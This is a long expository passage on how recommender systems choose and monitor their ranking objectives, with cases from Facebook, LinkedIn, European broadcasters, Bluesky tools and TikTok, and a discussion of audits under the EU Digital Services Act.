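The participants agreed that engagement ranking keeps users coming back and often makes a better product, but that engaging posts are often of lower quality and giving quality more weight improves long-term retention. The best evidence for the last point is a 2019 Facebook experiment, the Minimum Integrity Holdout. Facebook removed every quality signal, such as predictions of clickbait, from some users' feeds, and those users eventually used Facebook less. Iyer said the benefit of keeping such signals took two years to appear, while engagement fell immediately.

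Facebook stopped counting some kinds of engagement, probably reshares and comments, when it ranked political posts. Two other companies at the workshop said they did the same, but the meeting's rules prevent the organisers from naming them.

The workshop drew people who already cared about the problem, and outsiders cannot check what they said in private. Its propositions are best read as informed professional opinion, some better supported than others. They do suggest that for about a decade, large companies have had the technical means to rank by something other than engagement.

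### Representative results in LinkedIn's recruiter search

LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters ranks job candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company reranked them so that the top results would have about the same mix of men and women as everyone who met the search criteria.

The algorithm fills the list from the top. At each position k, it multiplies each group's share of qualified candidates by k, then rounds down to get the group's minimum number of candidates in the top k and rounds up to get its maximum. If a group is below its minimum, the position goes to that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the best remaining candidate from any group below its maximum.

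Suppose 40% of the qualified candidates are women, and the five highest scores all belong to men. The minimum number of women, rounded down, is zero in the first two positions, one in the first three or four, and two in the first five. The order becomes man, man, woman, man, woman. Women fill 40% of the positions, matching their share of the candidates, but get only 30.1% of the attention under the logarithmic exposure formula, because rounding down places each woman as late as the minimum allows.

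When LinkedIn tested the system live, the share of searches with representative results rose from about a third to 95%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then launched the system for all Recruiter users worldwide.

LinkedIn does not appear to have reported whether more women got jobs, and a recruiter who prefers men can still pass over the women in the ranking. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju studied the question in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021), an experiment in which people chose between freelancers from the website TaskRabbit. Fairer rankings generally increased the selection of under-represented candidates, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles.

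LinkedIn chose an objective that was easy to defend and easy to meet. The target gender mix comes from the candidates who already match the search, so if a recruiter's criteria exclude most women, the reranked list will also include few women.

### Public broadcasters and news publishers

Nikolaus Poechhacker's *Democratic Algorithms* (2024) is an ethnography of the people who built a recommender at a German public broadcaster. German broadcasting law requires such organisations to offer a diversity of opinions, but a video library's records mostly contain titles, keywords, descriptions and viewing histories. This makes variety of subject much easier to put into code than variety of opinion. A program can easily use these records to distinguish a cookery show from a football match, but it would struggle to detect that two talk shows with the keyword "pensions" take opposite positions.

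ZDF, a national public broadcaster in Germany, has built part of its mandate into its recommender. In 2023 its engineers reported that they had published explanations of their algorithms and the metrics they use to track public-service values. To give programmes fairer exposure, they had also changed the recommender to favour popular programmes less and to show some that it would not otherwise have recommended.

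The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the BBC and other broadcasters for *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022). BBC Sounds, the corporation's audio app, had replaced an outside supplier's recommender with one built by BBC staff. The BBC combines its models' predictions with "business rules", which can exclude or limit items even if a listener seems likely to play them. Editors can use these rules to express some of the BBC's values, especially about what not to recommend. But staff found it hard to measure the more ambitious purposes in the BBC's charter, and they still judged recommenders mainly by engagement. They considered the in-house recommender at BBC Sounds a success in a live test because listeners used its recommendations more.

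*Balancing Needs and Values* (Van Es and Nguyen, 2026) studied a leading commercial news platform in the Netherlands while the company developed recommendations based on its values. In workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and the technical team, the researchers found that technical features that fitted immediate business goals tended to take priority. They attribute this to practical constraints, and found that staff were willing to explore other values. Some participants also misunderstood how recommenders work, which made it harder to argue for an alternative.

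Karin van Es also co-leads *Beyond clicks! Value-driven recommendations*, a project with the publisher DPG Media. The project lists political neutrality, factual and understandable news, varied content and a broad audience as values that matter besides clicks and loyalty. The publisher can measure variety of subject and audience size with data it already has, but someone has to judge each article for neutrality, and readers will dispute those judgements.

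Researchers are still working out how to measure the values that are harder to quantify. One is normative diversity, meaning variety that serves a democratic purpose and not just a reader's taste. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (2026), a doctoral thesis that includes interviews at Dutch public broadcasters, examines how to evaluate a recommender on it. Until there is an accepted method, teams with a launch deadline will probably measure clicks instead. These conclusions come from a few organisations, and *A Balancing Act* (2025) notes that studies of how news media use recommenders are still scarce, particularly in small markets.

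### Letting users choose

A platform could let each person set their own objective instead of choosing one for everyone. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for Bluesky that lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language.

A language model first turns the description into a plan, with suggested sources and rules for what to include. The tool then collects posts from those sources, a language model scores each post against the user's instructions, and the tool sorts the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, using weights the user chooses. Users can inspect and edit every stage, so someone who finds too many product launches in a climate-policy feed can see which source they came from.

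Fifteen Bluesky volunteers tried the tool over several weeks. They discovered new posts, filtered out irrelevant and toxic ones, and felt more in control. They also had to work harder than usual, and some found it tiring to specify what they wanted. Many liked the idea of combining this kind of feed with an engagement-based one. The study can show that the tool works for motivated people, but not how many others would make the effort to use it.

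MySky, which offers simpler settings, has about 60,000 daily users. That is a sizable audience for an independent feed, but a small part of a network with tens of millions of registered accounts.

In 2022, Meta introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Facebook (*New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). They were still in use in March 2025, renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". The buttons produced far less data than likes do, so engineers had to train a model on fewer examples (Meta, 2022).

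Facebook's Your Algorithm controls, launched in October 2026, use large language models to interpret users' written requests. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, reports that Facebook may ask follow-up questions and that recommendations change within the same session. Users can also edit a list of interests Facebook has inferred from their behaviour. New interests get extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. After that, the old recommendations could return if a user keeps clicking on what she asked to see less of.

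Meta does not appear to have published how many people use Your Algorithm. Stray told Hendrix that typically only 1% or 2% of users touch earlier controls of this kind. People much more often press the "X" on a post, which removes it from the feed and signals that they didn't want it, because this takes one tap and has an immediate effect. Typing a sentence to Facebook takes more effort than tapping the "X" but less than building a feed in Bonsai, so use may fall somewhere in between.

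### Why individual choice leaves out non-users

User controls would serve only the interests of the person using them, even if everybody used them. Suppose a false rumour that a restaurant has poisoned a customer is about to reach 10,000 people in its town. The restaurant's owner loses the most from the rumour but has no setting that stops other people from seeing it. If 2% of those people have asked their app for less gossip, the rumour still reaches 9,800. Higher uptake would help only if the people who enjoy such rumours chose to give them up.

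Small publishers face a similar problem. All 10,000 people might want their local newspaper to survive, yet each might prefer a celebrity story tonight, because one reader makes almost no difference to the newspaper's income. If they all set their feeds to favor such stories, the newspaper closes, which none of them wanted. A shared rule that gave the newspaper 5% of exposure could suit them all better than their own settings. Economists call the newspaper's survival a public good because readers benefit from it whether or not they contribute.

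The same applies to hostility. As in the Twitter audit, people choosing for themselves would probably remove mainly attacks on their own side and leave the rest, since the targets of an attack do not control the feeds of those who enjoy it.

Personal controls are still valuable for objectives that mainly concern the user, such as avoiding upsetting subjects or seeing more of one's friends. A platform can offer them within limits that apply to everyone. For example, a user could choose between sport and politics while the system kept a minimum share for local news and demoted false rumours in every version of the feed.

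### Organisational obstacles

Missing data is often the first obstacle. Platforms record every tap by a user but may know little about a provider beyond an account name. A broadcaster that wants to recommend varied opinions needs descriptions that record the opinions in each programme. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that public broadcasters standardise these descriptions and share the cost of developing recommenders. It also called for teams that combine editorial and technical staff, which might clear up misconceptions like those van Es and Nguyen encountered.

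Staff incentives can keep a company from using a good measure even when it has the data. Suppose a quality signal lowers sessions by 0.1% in its first three months and raises them by 0.5% after two years. A team whose managers review its engagement figures every quarter would probably drop the signal long before sessions rose, even though keeping it would make the company more money. In his interview with Hendrix, Iyer said it was hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for an uncertain benefit in two years. He also recalled publishers telling Meta that they were producing things they were not proud of because the ranking rewarded them.

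Companies make the problem worse by treating their experiments as trade secrets, and university researchers cannot run tests as large. A young platform without years of its own results may therefore not know that quality signals can help retention, and will repeat mistakes larger competitors have already made.

Organisations tend to consult only their own people. The LinkedIn team stressed the need for agreement among product, legal, public relations, engineering and machine-learning staff. In the Dutch study, too, the people weighing up the values were all insiders. Readers and small publishers are harder to organise, and a product team that updates its ranking every few weeks has no natural time to ask them.

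The amount of computing required depends on what the system has to judge. A classifier needs to rate a post's hostility only once, and the rating can be used in everyone's feed. A personal instruction such as "fewer depressing stories, unless they are about my town" requires a separate judgement for each user and post. If a million users each have 1,000 candidate posts, that is a billion judgements per round. El Malki and colleagues list cost, delay and safety among the reasons why few platforms had put language models into their live recommenders. Engineers can reduce the computing by applying the language model only to the last few dozen posts, but then it cannot recover good posts that earlier stages removed. Facebook's new controls suggest that the largest companies can now afford the computing.

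### What failed and what was never tried

Some of the difficulties are technical, and more money and research could ease all of them. Survey answers are scarce, and predictions of them are often wrong. Most people never used the older tools for building custom feeds, which required users to write filters and keyword rules. There is no agreed measure of whether news serves democracy.

Other options have no published tests. Meta's team collected 76,263 answers to the question "Was this video worth your time?", more than for either of the other questions. An obvious experiment is to rank by the predicted answer, accept some loss of sessions and check whether users are better off after six months. Bakhshi and colleagues report a live test only for the question that predicted return visits. They do not say that revenue was the reason for this choice, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company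 rejected an idea because it would not work or because it would cost too much.

The successful launches suggest that cost influences which changes companies adopt. LinkedIn released its reranker to all users after it left business metrics unchanged, and Meta's survey model slightly increased sessions. Companies are most likely to launch and publicise changes like these, so the published record makes conflicts between social objectives and profit look rare. Larger changes can be expensive. El Malki and colleagues cite a group of Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years. In November 2021 these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others, which left fewer places for adverts. A platform that depends on advertising therefore has a strong reason to make such a feed only an option. The clearest documented case of cost restricting a change is Meta's limit on how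 much revenue its staff could sacrifice to remove scam adverts.

Revenue is not the only reason organisations rely on engagement. The BBC has no adverts on its British services, but its staff still fell back on engagement, partly because they lacked good measures of anything else. A public broadcaster also has to show that people use what they pay for.

### Who set the objectives

| Case | Who chose the objectives | What people outside the organisation decided |
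|---|---|---|
| Meta's survey-based ranking | Meta | Nothing, although users answered its question |
| LinkedIn's recruiter search | LinkedIn | Nothing, as far as is known |
| The German broadcaster in the ethnography, ZDF and the BBC | Lawmakers set broad purposes, and staff chose the measures | The purposes |
| Dutch news platform | Journalists, editors and technical staff | Nothing in the process that van Es and Nguyen studied |
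| MySky, Bonsai and Facebook's controls | Each user, within the options the developers offered | Settings for their own feeds |

In three of these nine cases, all public broadcasters, people outside the organisation set the general purposes of a ranking that everyone shares, but employees decided what to measure and how much weight to give it. In another three, users could make choices only for themselves. No case gave a representative group of users, providers or other affected people a binding say over a common ranking formula. Meta's system for balancing the audiences of housing adverts had to meet numerical targets agreed with someone outside the company, but only because the US government had sued.

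## Checking that the objectives still hold after launch

A ranking can pass its tests and launch with weights that everyone accepted, yet stop meeting its objectives within a year. Staff may not notice, because the metrics they watch daily are usually the ones they built the ranking to raise.

### How a sound design goes wrong

A measure tends to become less reliable once a system optimises it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the news app ranks articles by the predicted chance that readers will call their session worthwhile. The ranker will favour good articles, but also articles whose predictions are too high. Predicted satisfaction then keeps rising while readers' actual answers level off or fall.

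Creators make this worse by copying whatever the ranking rewards. Evidence of this appears in the articles that publishers submit, before the app ranks them. If the share of headlines with a provocative question rises from 5% to 20% soon after the app starts rewarding comments, publishers have probably noticed the change.

The audience changes too. If 600 of 1,000 readers are satisfied and 100 of the dissatisfied ones leave, satisfaction rises from 60% to 67% although nobody is happier. Detecting this requires following the same people over time and surveying those who have left.

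Engineers also keep adjusting the weights, and each adjustment can look harmless compared with the previous version. If twenty changes each reduce small publishers' exposure by 1%, the total reduction is 18%. Engineers would see the full loss only by comparing the current version with the one at launch.

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If satisfaction rises from 70% to 72% among 98% of readers and falls from 70% to 40% among the other 2%, the overall figure still rises to 71.4%.

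### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A well-documented case of a ranking objective going wrong began in January 2018. Adam Mosseri (2018), who ran Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would give priority to posts that started conversations, and to posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. He warned that many publishers would lose reach and promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

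Internal documents later revealed a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an investigation for the *Wall Street Journal*. The company measured success with a points system called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI:

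| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The disclosed points did not distinguish kind comments from hostile ones.

The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had declined.

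Publishers had noticed what the formula rewarded. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

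Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

Publishers and parties had reason to blame Facebook for their own choices, which weakens these accounts. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. However, Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from the company's data. They reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and one called the approach "an increasing liability".

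The data scientists also proposed remedies. The formula gave extra credit to posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this credit for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests in which false content spread less. When staff suggested extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but, according to a memo from that April, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, which was supposed to stand in for well-being, had become an objective in its own right.

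The weight of the "angry" reaction followed a similar course. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reconstructed its history for the *Washington Post*:

| Date | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook staff warned early on that the extra weight might favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. A proposal to cut the weight circulated that July, but managers rejected it at the last minute. When Facebook later set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not measurably change.

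The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objected to the *Post*'s emphasis on anger because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. The documents support that ratio, with 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones in a week. At five points each, these would earn 55 billion and about 2 billion points. But the angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that worried Facebook's staff, so they could still have a large effect on political and health posts despite earning a small share of all the points.

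Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which predated social media. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. Stone's point is fair, since the documents describe what people posted and saw but do not measure how much more divided they became. However, it does not answer the narrower complaint that the formula rewarded attacks when its stated purpose was to bring people closer. In August 2021 Facebook began putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

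### When creators respond to the ranking

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses game theory to study how creators compete for engagement. In the model, creators can raise engagement by investing in quality, which benefits users, or in tricks such as clickbait, which annoy users but take less effort. Users skip any post that would leave them worse off than not reading it.

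Here is a simple case with invented posts, in which tricks cost nothing:

engagement = quality + tricks

benefit to the user = 1 + quality − tricks

| Situation | Post | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before creators respond | A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| After they respond to engagement ranking | A | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
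| | B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| After they respond to random selection | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With the original posts, ranking by engagement always shows A and gives users a benefit of 1.6, compared with an average of 1.3 under random selection. But creators respond to engagement ranking by adding tricks up to the point where users would refuse the post, which reduces the benefit to zero. Under random selection, neither quality nor tricks earn extra exposure, so creators invest in neither and users get 1.0, more than they now get under engagement ranking.

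Immorlica and her co-authors prove that this reversal can happen whenever users are alike and would get some benefit even from a post that took no effort. They also show that when users differ in how much they tolerate tricks, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. But the results depend on the users, and in another version of the model, with two types of user, engagement ranking can serve people better than random selection. Real platforms also cannot observe quality directly, and creators do not respond as quickly or precisely as in the model.

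A trial on a few thousand users would miss this reversal, so the platform has to look for it after launch.

### A monitoring routine

The platform can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the ranking it launched with, and compare them with everyone else for at least a year. This would show the combined effect of many small changes. It would not fully show how creators adapt, because both groups see posts by the same creators. The platform should therefore also take a random sample of new posts every month, whether or not anyone saw them, and have people rate their quality and hostility by the same standards each time.

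Monitoring after launch should include separate results for each stakeholder group, such as new and long-standing users, speakers of each language, and small and large publishers. It should also cover the extremes within each group. For a feed that might harm vulnerable people, the share of users who get more than 50 distressing videos a day is more informative than the average number per user.

Surveys need questions that the ranker was never trained to predict. If the app ranks by predicted answers to "Was this session worthwhile?", it could ask a separate random sample what they would like to have seen less of, or whether they regret the time they spent. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), written partly by people who worked on Instagram's policies, adds that surveys must keep up with people's changing interests. The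 platform should still keep a few questions the same from year to year so that it can tell whether answers changed because opinions did or because the wording did.

A log of weight changes should record the old and new values, the reason, the evidence, who approved the change and when to review it. Recording the weights is not enough, because other parts of the system can cancel out their effect. Facebook halved the scores of posts it considered harmful, which normally pushed them far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average score was a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion and stayed at the top even with half that score. Engineers can catch such errors by running the same test posts through every new version and recording where each one ranks.

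The platform and the people who set the objectives should agree in advance on what would reopen the trade-offs. For the news app, the conditions might be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Predicted satisfaction exceeds survey answers by more than five points | Retrain the model, and look for a better measure |
| Small publishers' exposure is below its floor for two months in a row | Correct the ranking, or explain to the panel why the floor is unaffordable |
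| Any group's satisfaction falls by more than three points from its level at launch | Investigate, and suspend the latest changes |
| A measure moves outside the range that people considered when they set the weights | Ask for new swing weights |
| Two years have passed | Review all the objectives |

The figures are invented, and choosing them means judging how much each group should have to tolerate. Without agreed figures, a team can always decide that the latest decline is too small to matter.

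### The ethics of comparison groups

Withholding a protection from a comparison group can harm the people in it. In 2021 TikTok withheld a new safety feature, meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. It wanted to test whether the feature reduced the time they spent on the app (Carville and Mekelburg (2026), in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). The group included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. According to Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, an internal review found that 73% of the more than 7,500 videos he had viewed in his last two weeks had themes of sadness or personal struggles. The review does not establish that the feature would have saved him.

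New York's attorney general has added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok. The state also alleges that the company gave thousands of people, including children, a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing when they tried to reset their recommendations (Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok confirmed that some users keep the original experience during tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

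A group of 15 million was also much larger than most comparisons require. By the rule of thumb used earlier for field trials, 160,000 people per group are enough to detect an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting rare harms requires bigger groups, but withholding protection against those harms is also the hardest to defend. A platform could leave children out, set an end date and let an independent ethics board stop the test. It could introduce a safety feature region by region in random order, a few weeks apart, so that everyone soon gets it.

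### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

A company that monitors itself can still ignore what it finds, as Facebook did for over a year with the angry reaction. The DSA therefore adds outside checks on the risk assessments that very large platforms must write. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

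The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as Meta did with the monitor of its housing adverts. The Act limits the resulting conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the audit's result and excluding firms that have recently sold the platform related services.

Article 40 gives outsiders access to data. Regulators can order a platform to explain how its recommender works and how the company tests it. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. A separate rule covers researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

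With internal data, researchers could check for many of the failures described above. For example, they could compare satisfaction surveys of current users with earlier surveys of users who have since left. But they can only do this if the company collected the relevant data at the time.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and that the resulting "rabbit holes" can harm the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

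Officials described the EU's case against TikTok as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The regulators deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they analysed about 20,000 videos as well as internal documents. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" system, meant to vary the feed, was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want, instead of signals such as viewing time.

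TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of global annual revenue. The Commission had already issued preliminary findings against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll in February and over minors' accounts in July. In September, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals.

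### Objectives without an agreed threshold

An objective is hard to audit when nobody has decided how much harm is too much, as TikTok's risk report illustrates. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the 2025 report does not specify how much repetition the dispersion system tolerates, only that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The report gives one set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison, and rates the risk remaining after TikTok's safeguards as "Medium". This rating rests partly on the number of rule-breaking videos that TikTok removed, although dispersion deals with videos that break no rules. Isola also notes that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

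An auditor can identify all these gaps without a threshold, because it is a question of fact whether a company analysed a risk and whether its evidence concerns that risk. The Commission's finding on TikTok's risk assessment is therefore easier to support than its finding that the safeguards were inadequate.

An auditor can also measure whether a safeguard has any effect. Suppose that after watching several sad videos, users with the dispersion system get 36 sad videos among their next 100, and users without it get 40. The system works, but only slightly, and no measurement can determine whether 36 is acceptable.

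Comparing a design with feasible alternatives can still sometimes settle whether it is reasonable. If TikTok had tested a version that showed only 20 such videos, and users were as satisfied and watched for as long, it would be hard to call the present version reasonable. But if the alternative cut viewing time by 15%, the auditor would again have to weigh one objective against another, which is not an auditor's job.

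In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok and considers slow enforcement the DSA's great weakness. Enforcement relies on platforms' own reports, and regulators have to prove a breach without clear enough standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards and a duty on companies to prove that they comply, which would make audits faster and more predictable. The settlement on Meta's housing adverts set standards as figures, and the monitor could check each one.

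But a numerical limit can become a target. A platform allowed 20 sad videos in 100 has little reason to aim for 10, and it might relabel some videos to stay within the limit. The housing targets, for example, left a loophole for large adverts. A regulator could publish the limit but keep the test accounts and video samples secret. The Commission already keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, although this makes it harder for other researchers to check its results.

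Setting the missing threshold is a political decision that lawmakers have left to companies and regulators. A representative panel could recommend one after seeing the trade-offs at each level. Until someone with authority sets one, companies could at least publish their own limits before each audit, so auditors can check whether they kept to them.

### What published code can verify

Publishing the code may not be enough to let outsiders check a ranking. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that X's January 2026 release revealed less than earlier ones. Engineers had once written some preferences directly into the code, including special treatment of Elon Musk's posts. In the new system, any such preference would be inside the trained model, and X had not published the training data, the final model or the weights.

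X has since released a small working model and the weights for user actions. Outsiders can now check, for example, that the formula includes a rule limiting repeated posts by one author, and they can see when X changes a weight. They can't confirm that X's servers run the published version, or calculate a post's score without the live model's predictions, which differ for every user. Wiedemann believes the model has learned to favour right-wing populists because anger attracts engagement. Outsiders can't confirm or refute this from the code, but they can at least use test accounts to record which posts the feed promotes.

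A platform could close some of these gaps by letting users download the predictions and final score for each post in their feed. Volunteers could then check that the published formula produces the order they saw. An auditor with server access could compare the running software with the public version on random dates.

Facebook has long kept its ranking weights secret, partly for fear of helping manipulators. But in a model by Immorlica and her colleagues, publishing the formula could improve what users read, because creators who must work out how to manipulate a secret ranking may have less effort left for quality. That result assumes that users are alike and refuse bad posts, so it is weak evidence about a real platform. Secrecy did not stop people from gaming Facebook's formula, however. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people who wanted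 more reach had discovered this.
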